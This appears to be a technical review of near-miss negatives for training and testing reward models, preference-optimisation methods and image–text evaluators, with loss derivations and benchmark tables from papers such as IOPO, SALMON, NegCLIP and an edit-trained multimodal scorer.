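$$\Delta = \big[s(x_1, y_1) - s(x_1, y_2)\big] + \big[s(x_2, y_2) - s(x_2, y_1)\big]$$

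$$\Delta = \big[s(x_1, y_1) - s(x_2, y_1)\big] + \big[s(x_2, y_2) - s(x_1, y_2)\big]$$

The first line compares responses and the second compares instructions, and the totals are identical. Unlike running DPO on both instructions, IOPO adds the two leads before applying $\sigma$, so a large lead on one instruction can make up for a wrong ranking on the other.

In the primary-colours example with a bonus of 1, the right answer led by 5 points under the additive question and trailed by 1 under the subtractive question. IOPO adds these leads to get 4, so its loss is only 0.02 even though one ranking is wrong. DPO's losses for the two questions would be 0.01 and 1.31, so DPO would keep correcting the wrong ranking. IOPO's low loss here would be a serious weakness in training a reward model that already had a strong general preference. It may matter less for a policy, whose implicit reward is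 zero for every response when training starts.

Zhang and colleagues tested the parts of the method by training on the same data with only the response comparisons or only the instruction comparisons, applying $\sigma$ to each comparison separately. The TRACE training data contain about 119,000 instructions with an average of 4.4 constraints each. In the table, the first figure is for Qwen2 7B and the second for Llama 3.1 8B. IFEval and ComplexBench are instruction-following benchmarks from other groups.

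| Training | TRACE, several constraints | IFEval, strict scoring | ComplexBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on other preference pairs | 67.2%, 69.2% | 52.7%, 71.5% | 70.9%, 70.8% |
| Response comparisons only | 67.1%, 69.0% | 56.7%, 77.9% | 71.3%, 70.1% |
| Instruction comparisons only | 66.7%, 69.6% | 55.1%, 77.3% | 71.0%, 69.2% |
| IOPO | 68.9%, 70.7% | 59.9%, 78.2% | 72.6%, 71.8% |

IOPO beat DPO by an average of 2.8 points with Qwen and 2.5 with Llama across the study's eight measures. Ordinary DPO comparisons between responses in the near-miss data account for a little under half of that average gain, and for nearly all of the gain on IFEval with Llama. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the data, in which the losing response is a good answer to a slightly different instruction.

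The full loss added another 1.5 and 1.4 points on average over response comparisons alone. Since it contains the same terms, the gain must come from how it combines them, though differences this small may partly be chance. IOPO needs twice as much memory as DPO because it processes four pairings at a time, and it took 34 hours to train, compared with 26 for DPO.

### Corrupted instructions

Pham, Sun and Iyyer (2024), in *Suri*, used only the comparison between instructions. They wanted to train a model to write texts of several thousand words, for which human preferences are expensive to collect. For each of 20,000 human-written texts, GPT-4 Turbo wrote an instruction that could have produced it, consisting of a main goal and about ten constraints. GPT-4 Turbo then made small edits to the constraints so that the text would break them.

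Their training method, I-ORPO, adapts an earlier method called odds ratio preference optimisation. For a text $y$, its true instruction $x$ and the corrupted instruction $x'$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{I-ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y \mid x)}{\text{odds}(y \mid x')}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{1 - P(y \mid x)}$$

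The first term is the standard supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss, which trains the model to reproduce the text from its true instruction. The second trains the model to assign the text a higher probability under the true instruction than under the corrupted one. Pham and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.4.

The table below compares I-ORPO with supervised fine-tuning alone. In the first two rows, a model is right if it gives the human-written text a higher probability under the true instruction than under an altered one. In the third, human annotators checked 30 newly generated texts against the constraints.

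| Measure | SFT only | I-ORPO |
|---|---|---|
| Right instruction, one constraint | 81.2% | 98.4% |
| Right instruction, all constraints, one corrupted | 91.0% | 98.3% |
| Constraints fully satisfied in new texts | 67% | 68% |

The model became almost perfect at detecting a corrupted instruction but no better at obeying the constraints. Annotators did prefer its texts for coherence in 72% of comparisons and for informativeness in 73%, so the training apparently improved its writing in other ways.

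The form of the loss is one possible explanation. A policy can satisfy the second term by making the human-written text less likely whenever an instruction looks edited. The loss doesn't specify which text would suit the corrupted instruction, and it never compares two texts under the same instruction, although a policy has to choose between such texts when it writes. Length may also have revealed which instructions were corrupted, since those averaged 386 tokens and the true ones averaged 411. Pham and colleagues list the effect of such surface features as an open question.

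The comparison also doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the corrupted instructions, because I-ORPO was trained on instructions with one constraint each, while the SFT model was trained on instructions with varying numbers of constraints.

### Reversing the constraints that a response breaks

IOPO needs a response that satisfies every constraint in each instruction, and such responses become rarer as the number of constraints grows. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by changing the instruction to fit the response.

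Suppose an instruction asks for a formal reply of fewer than 200 words. One reply is short but informal, and another is formal but too long. Each satisfies one constraint, so neither is clearly better. Reversing the formality constraint, which the short reply breaks, gives "an informal reply of fewer than 200 words". The short reply meets both constraints of this new instruction, and the long reply meets neither. Reversing the length constraint instead gives "a formal reply of at least 200 words", and then the long reply meets both and the short reply neither.

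Let $x_i$ be the instruction after every constraint that response $y_i$ breaks has become its opposite. The loss is DPO's with a margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(x_i, y_i) - s(x_i, y_j) - \gamma d\big)$$

Here $d$ is the number of constraints on which the two responses differ, so the policy has to separate the responses by a larger margin when they differ on more constraints. Huang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.05. As in the crossed colour records, each response wins under one instruction and loses under the other.

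Llama 3.1 8B trained with the method scored 67.1% on SysBench, which tests whether a model follows standing instructions over several turns, compared with 62.5% when trained with DPO. On Multi-IF, another multi-turn test, it scored 69.2% compared with 66.7%. The method also beat DPO on both tests with the three other models in the study. Some of the gain may come from more usable data, because any two responses that differ on a constraint now produce two training pairs.

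The method assumes that a constraint and its opposite are equally useful for training. This is plausible for a word limit, but less so for a narrow requirement such as "end with an emoji", because nearly every response satisfies its opposite.

### Reward models that take a written principle

Some reward models receive a written principle or rubric describing a good response, along with the prompt and response. Near-misses of a principle are easy to produce, since changing "prefer the shorter answer" to "prefer the longer answer" reverses the label on a pair of responses to the same prompt.

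Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *SALMON*, built an early version. Their procedure had four steps:

1. A language model wrote two responses to each prompt and compared them under each of a list of principles.
2. The researchers gave every principle a negative counterpart.
3. For each training example, they drew a random set of principles and negated some of them.
4. The principle with the strongest preference between the two responses decided the label.

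Some negative principles were not near-misses. One, paired with a principle about answering succinctly, described a response that avoids the task altogether, which changes much more than length.

Sun and colleagues then changed the principles at test time. Two of their tests used human preferences, one set about helpfulness and the other about harmlessness. A third test added a sentence of self-praise to mislead the evaluator.

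| Principles given to the reward model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Self-praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be helpful | 72.1% | 64.1% | 17.3% |
| Be harmless | 59.2% | 71.2% | 15.0% |
| Don't comment on your own response | 69.8% | 66.9% | 89.8% |
| None (an ordinary reward model) | 71.8% | 70.3% | 56.3% |

The model's preferences did follow the principles. Switching from helpfulness to harmlessness principles changed accuracy by 13 points in one direction and 7 in the other, and adding one prohibition moved the model from usually favoring self-praise to usually rejecting it. But without that prohibition, the model was far easier to fool than the ordinary reward model, and Sun and colleagues wrote the prohibition only after seeing a policy praise itself.

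In a later, broader test, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style. They trained RewardAnything, an eight-billion-parameter generative judge, on 150 of them and tested it on the other 50. It ranked 81.9% of response pairs correctly, close to GPT-4.1's 82.5% and above the 71.3% scored by the language model it was built from.

The right baseline is higher than the 50% expected from guessing. A version trained and run without principles scored 67.4%, and an older scalar reward model, FsfairX, scored 71.4%. Responses that follow a principle well are evidently often better in general. The results show that the judge can use principles it has not seen before, but they don't show how often its choice changes when a principle is reversed.

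### Testing reversals directly

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran that test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general language model not trained specifically as a judge. They took medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by clinicians, and had another language model reverse one criterion for each response. The judge changed its verdict in 16.8% of cases when Gemma had written the response and 32.2% when Llama had. When they kept the criterion and replaced a response that satisfied it with one that broke it, the verdict changed in 37.7% of 493 cases.

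Bagaria and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict the judge's verdicts from the criterion alone, and the classifiers did better than chance. So part of the judge's score was the earlier term $f$, which depends on the specification but not on the response.

Some verdicts should have stayed the same. If a criterion requires a response to recommend a drug, its reversal may require the response to recommend against it, and a response that never mentions the drug fails both. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, which were checked only qualitatively. Still, these problems would have to be very common to explain why two-thirds or more of the verdicts did not change. The result applies to a small model from 2024, and it shows that putting a rubric in the prompt does not guarantee that the judge will follow it.

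*Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a stricter test for personalised reward models, which infer a user's taste from past choices. The test reverses those choices and counts only cases in which the model was right at first and the reversed history clearly implies the opposite answer. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) reports that judges working directly from a rubric tend to change their scores when someone merely rewords or reorders it. A good test therefore also needs harmless changes as a control, because a changed verdict after a reversal is evidence of understanding only if the same judge keeps its verdict when the meaning is unchanged.

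### The cost of checking

Near-misses produce more false negatives than unrelated instructions, so they need more checking. Most projects check their test data but little of their training data. Zhang and colleagues paid professional annotators to verify 1,042 test instructions but decided that checking the 119,000 training instructions would cost too much. Pham examined 50 of 20,000 corrupted instructions by hand. Yu and colleagues had two people check every ranking in their benchmark but none in their training set.

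Filtering takes less work but discards much of the data. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn written human feedback into yes-or-no principles, such as whether a response contains inline comments. They kept a principle only if all the other annotators had made a similar point, which reduced 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. Three volunteers then checked 126 of the results, and their majority verdict agreed with the extracted principle and answer 88.9% of the time, so roughly one label in nine was doubtful even after filtering.

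Other methods create labels without new human annotation. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) adds constraints to an instruction one at a time and treats the response written before each constraint was added as failing to meet it. But a response can meet a constraint by accident. For example, it may already be cheerful before the instruction asks for a cheerful tone. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) takes a later step from a worked solution and labels it wrong as the next step. This expanded 26,000 training pairs to about 220,000, and because the steps are unedited, they carry no traces of editing. Some of these steps could still be acceptable if the solver had only skipped something obvious.

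A model may gain nothing from following principles if the principles are poor. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, judges became barely more accurate when they used principles they had written themselves. Keeping only the principles that had led to the right verdict raised accuracy on RewardBench's difficult chat subset by 1.9 points for one model and 4.0 for another. This filter requires the correct answers, so the result shows how much good principles could help, but not how to find them without those answers. In *C2* (2026), self-written rubrics made one reasoning reward model less accurate.

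### Does sensitivity to one kind of edit carry over?

A model that learns to detect a changed word limit might still miss a changed tone. The best evidence of transfer comes from policies and generative judges. IOPO's largest gains were on IFEval, which was not used in its training, and RewardAnything handled 50 new principles. But both were trained on many kinds of requirement, and the same researchers wrote RewardAnything's training and test principles under the same five headings. I-ORPO trained on instructions with one constraint and then detected a single corrupted constraint among about ten, but GPT-4 Turbo made all the corruptions in the same way.

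Transfer also appears limited. Fine-tuning on Contrast Instructions barely changed accuracy on ordinary preferences. Image–text models trained on swapped words alone improved less on replaced words than models trained on replacements.

A cleaner test would use only kinds of edit that were absent from the reward model's training. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) does this for policies by keeping the constraints in its test set, IFBench, separate from those used in training. The same approach would suit reward models, which could be trained on instructions with changed numbers, for instance, and tested on instructions with changed formats.

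Variety within each kind of edit probably matters too. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026), a paper on document search, uses a language model to split a query into separate requirements and violate each one in several ways, so that the search model doesn't just learn to spot one pattern of alteration. For a word limit, that could mean changing the number in one example, turning a maximum into a minimum in another, and counting sentences instead of words in a third.

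## Swapped colours, counts and positions in image–text evaluators

Picture captions suit near-miss training because changing one word can make a caption false, and the result can be checked against the picture. Researchers have trained evaluators on such edits since 2022, and in 2026 the method improved the output of image generators. But an evaluator that reliably spots an edited caption may still be poor at picking the most accurate of several captions written by a model. Training on the model's own mistakes has worked better for that task.

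### Why CLIP could ignore word order

CLIP has one network that turns a picture into a vector and another that turns a caption into a vector. Its score for a pair is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. In each training step, CLIP has to match every picture in a batch to its own caption and every caption to its own picture.

The other captions in the batch describe unrelated pictures, so the nouns alone usually identify the right caption. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested how well models match captions to pictures without word order. BLIP, a model similar to CLIP, ranked a correct caption first for 81% of COCO pictures, and for 69% after the researchers shuffled the words of every caption. CLIP fell from 50% to 34%. The researchers concluded that models can do well under this kind of training while ignoring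 word order.

They also tested the models on captions with two parts swapped, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP chose the true caption in 59% of the relation tests and 62% of the attribute tests, where guessing would give 50%. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) locates the failure in the comparison between picture and text rather than in either network alone. If that is right, a model may already encode information that its score doesn't reflect.

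### NegCLIP

Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with two kinds of hard negative. For each caption, a program swapped two nouns, adjectives, adverbs, verb phrases or noun phrases. For each picture in a batch, they also added a similar one, chosen from its three nearest neighbours.

Let $S_{jk}$ be the similarity between picture $j$ and caption $k$, and let $S^-_{jk}$ be the similarity between picture $j$ and the altered version of caption $k$. Leaving out a scaling constant, the loss for matching $N$ pictures to captions is

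$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{S_{jj}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{S_{jk}} + \sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{S^-_{jk}}}$$

The second sum in the denominator is the only change from CLIP's loss. The other half of the loss, which matches captions to pictures, leaves out the altered captions because they have no matching pictures.

| Test | Guessing | CLIP | Ordinary fine-tuning on COCO | NegCLIP |
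|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 50% | 59% | 63% | 81% |
| Attributes | 50% | 62% | 65% | 71% |
| Word order, COCO | 20% | 46% | 36% | 86% |
| Word order, Flickr30k | 20% | 59% | 50% | 91% |
| Correct COCO caption ranked first | – | 50% | 59% | 56% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the models better at ranking COCO captions but worse at word order, which supports the argument about the shortcut. NegCLIP improved on every test of order and lost only three points in ranking captions.

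The results for individual relations are less impressive. NegCLIP scored 99% on "wearing" and 97% on "holding", where the reversed caption is usually absurd. It scored 50%, no better than guessing, on "to the left of" and "to the right of", where both captions are equally plausible. The 81% average gives all 48 relations equal weight, although these two make up 65% of the test cases. On "behind", accuracy fell from 56% to 29%. Much of the gain may therefore come from favouring captions that sound likely. Hsieh and colleagues later concluded that tests with such clues had greatly overstated the benefits of hard negatives.

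*A Picture is Worth More Than 77 Text Tokens* (Urbanek, Bordes and colleagues, 2024) later tested NegCLIP on false captions from a different source. People described 7,805 pictures in detail, then a language model wrote short summaries and false versions of them. Across whole pictures and their parts, NegCLIP preferred the true summary 56.0% of the time and the original CLIP 60.8%. On whole pictures alone, NegCLIP did better than CLIP, at 76.7% against 67.6%. In the strictest test, five true summaries all had to score above the false one, which would happen one time in six with random scores. CLIP passed 24.1% of the time and NegCLIP 4.8%, so NegCLIP's scores varied a great deal between true captions. This fits the overreaction to harmless rewording that Kamath and colleagues found.

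### Counting to ten

*Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023) applied the idea to numbers and suggested two reasons why CLIP counts badly. First, captions rarely give exact numbers above six, since people write "a group of" instead. Second, an exact number seldom helps to distinguish a picture's caption from the others in a batch.

They collected web captions containing a number from "two" to "ten" and ran an object detector on each picture. They kept a pair only if the number matched the count of the most common object, which removed captions where the number was a date, an age or an address. For each remaining caption $t$, they made a false copy $t'$ with a different random number. With $e$ as the picture's vector, the counting loss for one example is

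$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{count}} = -\log \frac{\exp(e \cdot t)}{\exp(e \cdot t) + \exp(e \cdot t')} = -\log \sigma(e \cdot t - e \cdot t')$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss for two captions of the same picture. The researchers added it to CLIP's usual loss and drew 1/32 of each batch from the counting data.

The CountBench benchmark has 540 pictures, 60 for each of nine numbers. For each picture, the model scores nine captions that differ only in the number, so guessing would be right 11% of the time.

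| Training of the small CLIP model | CountBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 31.7% |
| Fine-tuned on general web data | 32.9% |
| Counting data, without the counting loss | 44.3% |
| Counting loss, without the detector check | 49.8% |
| Counting loss and detector check | 75.9% |

The method needed both the false captions and the detector's check. Without the check, many of the "true" numbers were not counts of anything in the picture, and accuracy was 26 points lower. The method barely changed average accuracy on ordinary image classification.

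In the training data, the number in a caption still hinted at whether the caption was false. The researchers kept about 37,000 examples for each number from two to six but only about 1,500 for ten. If they drew the false numbers evenly, "ten" appeared in at least 23,000 false captions, so a model could lower its loss by scoring "ten" low for every picture. Doing so would not help on CountBench, where each number is right equally often, but it may have contributed to the weaker results on some of the higher numbers.

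The training also improved image generation. The researchers trained two versions of the image generator Imagen, one using the original CLIP text network to encode prompts and the other using the counting version. When asked for two to ten of some object, the first drew the right number 20% of the time and the second 50%. The result shows that the counting version's text vectors carried more information about number. It doesn't show whether that version's scores would make a good training signal, because the researchers did not use CLIP as a reward model here.

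### Reward models for image generators

Developers who train image generators with reinforcement learning need an evaluator that judges both beauty and accuracy. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well popular reward models could pick which of two prompts matched a given picture. Random guessing would score 50% on every test.

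| Evaluator | Word order (Winoground) | Position (WhatsUp) | Counting (CVBench) | Human preferences between pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 55.4% | 48.9% | 57.8% | 57.1% |
| PickScore | 54.6% | 50.6% | 52.8% | 61.6% |
| HPSv3 | 66.9% | 85.9% | 62.7% | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, from which HPSv3 was built | 83.4% | 97.0% | 70.5% | 56.6% |

Text reward models mostly kept the ability to match prompts and responses that they had gained in pretraining. The last two rows show that HPSv3, by contrast, lost 8 to 17 points on these three tests after training on more than a million ordinary preference pairs, each with two pictures for one prompt. The two pictures often differ in polish as well as accuracy, so looks alone can predict many of the labels.

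Su and colleagues first tried gentler forms of preference training. Updating fewer parameters, or averaging the trained model with the original, preserved little of what preference training otherwise erodes. Training the model's probability of answering "Yes" when asked if the picture is a good image of the prompt preserved more, but the resulting model predicted human preferences about two points less accurately.

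The CrossPairs method mixes the usual preference pairs with pairs that have one picture and two prompts, one right and one wrong. The one-picture pairs come from existing datasets of questions and answers about pictures, and needed no new images or annotators. Because both prompts share a picture, its general appeal cancels out. On GenEval, a benchmark of prompts about objects, colours, counts and positions, the resulting reward model beat the baselines by an average of 4.0% in best-of-N selection and 5.5% in reinforcement learning. A general preference for naturally worded prompts cannot explain the best-of-N gain, because all the candidates share a prompt.

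Tang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling*, altered the pictures instead. GPT-5 wrote prompts describing the positions of several objects, then changed one or more of those positions. One image generator drew both versions and, given the original prompt, the reward model learned to score the first picture above the second. Human reviewers removed pairs in which the first picture did not follow its prompt, leaving 80,000 pairs.

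The resulting model, SpatialScore, chose correctly on 95.8% of 365 test pairs made in the same way, compared with 95.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 89.0% for GPT-5 and 65.2% for HPSv3. Part of SpatialScore's advantage could come from how the pairs were made. The right picture always came from an original prompt and the wrong one from an altered prompt, so the model may have learned to reject unusual layouts. Using each pair a second time, with the altered prompt as the true one, would remove that cue.

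The reinforcement learning results are better evidence because they come from other groups' benchmarks. Training the generator FLUX.1-dev with SpatialScore raised its score for spatial relations on DPG-Bench from 87.1% to 93.2%. Training it with GenEval's automatic checker as the reward instead lowered the score to 74.2%. GenEval's prompts follow a short template, and the skill learned from them did not carry over to longer prompts.

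Reinforcement learning may help more than best-of-N selection when a generator gets positions wrong. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth* (2026) found that reinforcement learning's advantage over selection came mostly from prompts about position. The untrained generator rarely draws the right layout, so a selector has few good pictures to choose from.

### A small scorer trained on edited captions

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (October 2026) examines the choice of negatives more closely than any of this earlier work. Its main experiments concern models that describe pictures or answer questions about them, so the input is a picture and a prompt, and the output is text.

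The researchers took Qwen3-VL, an openly available vision–language model, and froze it. They averaged its internal state over the tokens of the response at one intermediate layer, which gives a vector $h$. The score is

$$s(x, y) = w^\top h(x, y)$$

where $x$ is the picture and prompt, $y$ is the response, and $w$ is the only thing that training changes. In the smallest version, with two billion parameters, $w$ has 2,048 numbers.

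The training data began as 70,000 long captions from PixMo, a public collection of described pictures. A program edited the text to produce the wrong versions, in one example changing the fence next to a pair of horses from red to blue. In a 15,000-pair version of the data, about two-thirds of the wrong versions changed only colours, numbers, sizes or spatial words. In the rest, the program reordered and dropped sentences, attached the end of another picture's caption, or substituted another picture's caption entirely. No person or model labelled any of the pairs, although the researchers used a labelled benchmark to choose the layer. On the four-billion-parameter model, the chosen layer scored 5.8 points higher than the last one.

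Each batch has $B = 8$ true captions and their eight altered versions. The loss compares every true caption with every altered one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{B^2} \sum_{i,j=1}^{B} \log \sigma\big(\beta (s_i^+ - s_j^-)\big)$$

Here $s_i^+$ is the score of true caption $i$ with its own picture, $s_j^-$ is the score of altered caption $j$ with its own picture, and $\beta = 0.1$ sets the scale. Only 8 of the 64 comparisons compare a caption with its own altered copy, and the other 56 involve two different pictures.

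### What the ideal score measures

The 56 comparisons between different pictures have a known ideal solution. Let $a$ and $b$ be two picture–caption pairs. Let $P(a)$ be how often $a$ occurs among the true pairs and $Q(a)$ how often it occurs among the altered ones. The two can meet in training in two ways, with $a$ as the true pair or with $b$ as the true pair. If the score of $a$ exceeds that of $b$ by $\delta$, their part of the loss is

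$$-P(a)\,Q(b) \log \sigma(\beta\delta) \;-\; P(b)\,Q(a) \log \sigma(-\beta\delta)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best gap:

$$\beta\delta = \log \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)} - \log \frac{P(b)}{Q(b)}$$

One scoring rule produces this gap for every $a$ and $b$ at once:

$$s^*(x, y) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} + C$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of caption $y$ among true captions for $x$, $q(y \mid x)$ is its probability under the negative sampler, and $C$ is a constant. The ideal score measures how much more likely a caption is to be an original than a sampled negative, and it has no term for how wrong the caption is.

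Any difference between true and altered captions therefore affects the reward. Suppose a stock phrase appeared in 40% of true captions and 10% of altered ones, and nothing else differed. With $\beta = 1$, a caption with the phrase would score $\log(0.4/0.1) - \log(0.6/0.9) \approx 1.8$ points higher than one without it, whatever the picture showed.

In one experiment, the researchers trained a scorer to prefer human captions to captions that a model had written for the same pictures. On Multimodal RewardBench, which asks which of two responses about a picture is better, the scorer got 36%, below the 50% expected from guessing. When it chose among a model's captions, its picks contained more invented objects than randomly chosen captions did. It had apparently learned to recognise human authorship, which doesn't help when a model wrote every candidate.

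The formula describes an idealised scorer. The eight comparisons between a caption and its own copy follow different mathematics and shift the solution somewhat. A linear scorer also cannot represent every possible log ratio. If training penalises large weights with strength $\lambda$, the best linear scorer satisfies

$$w^* = \frac{\beta}{\lambda}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-\beta\, w^{*\top} d)\; d\big], \qquad d = h^+ - h^-$$

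where $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the vectors of a true and an altered caption. The scorer's direction is thus an average of the differences between true and altered captions, with more weight on the pairs it still gets wrong. The researchers' actual optimiser does not solve exactly this problem, so they measured the trained scorers instead of deriving them. But the equation explains why changing the edits can change what the scorer rewards.

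### Random captions and single edits

If the negatives are captions of randomly chosen pictures, $q(y \mid x)$ is the caption's overall frequency. The ideal score is then the pointwise mutual information between picture and caption, which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance.

The researchers use a simplified model to show what such a score can miss. In this model, 80% of the captions for the apple picture are about apples, compared with 1% of all captions, and 90% of captions on any topic are correct.

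| Caption | Share of captions for this picture | Share of random captions | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| About apples, correct | 72% | 0.9% | log 80 ≈ 4.4 |
| About apples, incorrect | 8% | 0.1% | log 80 ≈ 4.4 |

The share of correct captions appears in both columns and cancels, so the score identifies the topic and is indifferent to the error. Now let each negative be an edited copy that keeps the topic and turns a correct caption into an incorrect one, or the reverse. The original is the correct version 90% of the time. If $\Delta$ is the lead of the correct version, the average loss (with $\beta = 1$) is

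$$-0.9 \log \sigma(\Delta) - 0.1 \log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

The loss is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.9$, which corresponds to a lead of $\log 9$, or about 2.2 points. Training on edits can therefore produce the right ranking even if some original captions contain mistakes.

The simplified model treats correctness as a property of the caption alone, like a spelling mistake, but whether "four red apples" is correct depends on the picture. People seldom write that caption for a picture of three apples, so with unlimited data the ideal score learned from random captions would also be lower for this mismatch. In practice, the count rarely affects training. If one random caption in a thousand is about apples on a plate, the number of apples can decide at most one comparison in a thousand, and the topic decides the rest. With single edits, the changed fact is the intended clue in every comparison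 between a caption and its edited copy.

The two-billion-parameter model, fully fine-tuned with only captions of other pictures as negatives, told true captions from these negatives 99% of the time. However, it scored 55.9% on Multimodal RewardBench, slightly below the untrained model's 56.3%. Training with altered captions of the same picture as negatives gave a score of 58.2%.

The same comparison was repeated for scorers of generated pictures. An image generator drew one picture from a true prompt and another from an edited version, starting from the same random noise so that the two would otherwise look alike. Scorers trained on these pairs agreed with 56.0% of the labels for generated pictures in MMRB2, a later benchmark. Scorers trained on pictures of unrelated prompts agreed with 52.7%, less than the 53.2% they would have matched by always choosing the more common label.

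### Benchmark results

The table gives results on VL-RewardBench, which the researchers did not use to choose any settings. The untrained model judges a response by the probability it assigns to the text.

| Evaluator | Overall | Hallucination | Reasoning | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit-trained, 32B | 72.4% | 81.0% | 66.3% | 47.5% |
| Edit-trained, 8B | 68.2% | 76.5% | 63.1% | 42.5% |
| Edit-trained, 2B | 66.9% | 76.2% | 58.7% | 42.5% |
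| Untrained, 8B | 54.2% | 55.4% | 56.1% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | – | – | – |

Beating GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, by 6.6 points is a strong result for a scorer with a few thousand trained numbers and no preference labels. Training used about a thousandth as much computation as fine-tuning the whole model. However, hallucination makes up 60% of the benchmark, and the edits specifically train the scorer to recognise false details. If the three categories counted equally, the 32B scorer would get 64.9%, and it did no better than guessing in the general category.

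On the other two benchmarks, the 32B scorer did about as well as GPT-4o. It averaged 59.9% on MMRB2, while the same frozen model scored 64.6% as a generative judge. The model evidently contains information that the linear scorer does not extract.

Edits also compared well with curated data, especially when few parameters were trained. With 15,000 pairs each, a small scorer trained on edits beat one trained on RLAIF-V, a set of AI-labelled preference pairs, by 3 to 4 points on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench. But fine-tuning the whole 2B model on the RLAIF-V pairs gave 61.3% on those categories, compared with 57% to 58% for the small scorers trained on edits.

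### The length artefact

The results on the safety and bias questions in Multimodal RewardBench make no sense as a measure of safety. The 2B scorer got 99.8% right, the 8B scorer 18.7% and the 32B scorer 74.2%. The researchers traced the differences to response length. Although the training recipe was the same, the 2B scorer tended to give short responses higher scores (correlation −0.57), while the 8B scorer tended to favour long ones (correlation +0.44).

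About two-thirds of the edits left the caption's length unchanged, but that is not enough to prevent a length bias. When a caption and its altered copy are equally long, a preference for length adds the same amount to both scores and cannot affect the loss, so training on such pairs does not remove it. The other comparisons in the batch involve captions of different pictures, whose lengths differ for incidental reasons, and these can push the preference in either direction.

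This shows a general limit of near-misses. Holding a feature constant stops the model from learning to use it as a clue, but does not teach the model to ignore it. Learning to ignore it requires comparisons in which the feature varies without predicting the label, like the ties and borrowed responses in RRM.

The artefact also distorts the overall scores on Multimodal RewardBench, where the 2B scorer appears to beat the 8B scorer, 70.8% to 65.9%. On the five categories that the researchers consider meaningful for these scorers, the 8B scorer leads, 65.8% to 60.2%.

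### Two scorers with the same benchmark score

The theory predicts that different edits can produce different rewards. To test this, the researchers measured how much each edit lowered CLIP's score for the caption. They trained one 2B scorer on the quarter of the pairs with the largest drops and another on a quarter where CLIP's score barely changed.

| Test | Edits that CLIP detects | Edits that CLIP misses |
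|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench, main categories | 60.3% | 59.7% |
| VL-RewardBench, hallucination | 78.4% | 72.0% |
| VL-RewardBench, reasoning | 56.8% | 63.4% |

The two seem interchangeable on the first benchmark, but they differ by more than six points on each of the others, in opposite directions. A smaller experiment with the 4B model showed a 4.4-point gap in hallucination.

The difference between the two sets of edits is less clear. CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens of a caption, and these captions average 150 words. In 43% of the pairs, the edit came after that limit, and the researchers drew the second set from those pairs. The sets may therefore differ mainly in whether the error comes early or late in the caption, rather than in how easy it is to see in the picture. Either way, the choice of edits changed what the scorer rewarded, and one benchmark did not reveal the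 change.

Most other changes made little difference. Increasing the number of altered words per caption from one to three to about fourteen raised accuracy on the training task from 82.0% to 99.6%, but scores on both benchmarks stayed within about a point. All 540 combinations of optimiser settings tested reached at least 99.5% on the training task, and choosing among them by benchmark score would have gained 0.03 points.

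### Choosing among a policy's own captions

Best-of-N selection is a harder test, because every candidate comes from the same policy and none contains a planted error. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* used 16 captions per picture and measured the share of selected captions that mentioned an object not in the picture. The "retrained" column gives results for a scorer trained on the policy's own errors. The last column shows what a perfect selector would achieve.

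| Policy and picture set | Policy's default caption | Edit-trained 8B scorer | Retrained scorer | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, first set | 34.6% | 37.6% | 31.2% | 6.6% |
| 8B, first set | 37.4% | 40.0% | 33.2% | 9.0% |
| 2B, second set | 36.2% | 39.6% | 29.4% | 5.6% |
| 8B, second set | 40.2% | 41.4% | 34.4% | 9.4% |

The edit-trained scorer did slightly worse than taking the policy's default caption, even though nearly every picture had an accurate caption among its candidates. None of the edit-trained scorers clearly improved on the default.

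To check whether the scorers could still detect errors, the researchers added captions with one planted mistake to each pool. The scorers ranked the original above its faulty copy at least 93% of the time, but the score difference was only 0.3 to 1.1 standard deviations of the scores in the pool. The sixteen real captions also varied in wording, length and choice of detail, which affected the scores enough to hide a mistake.

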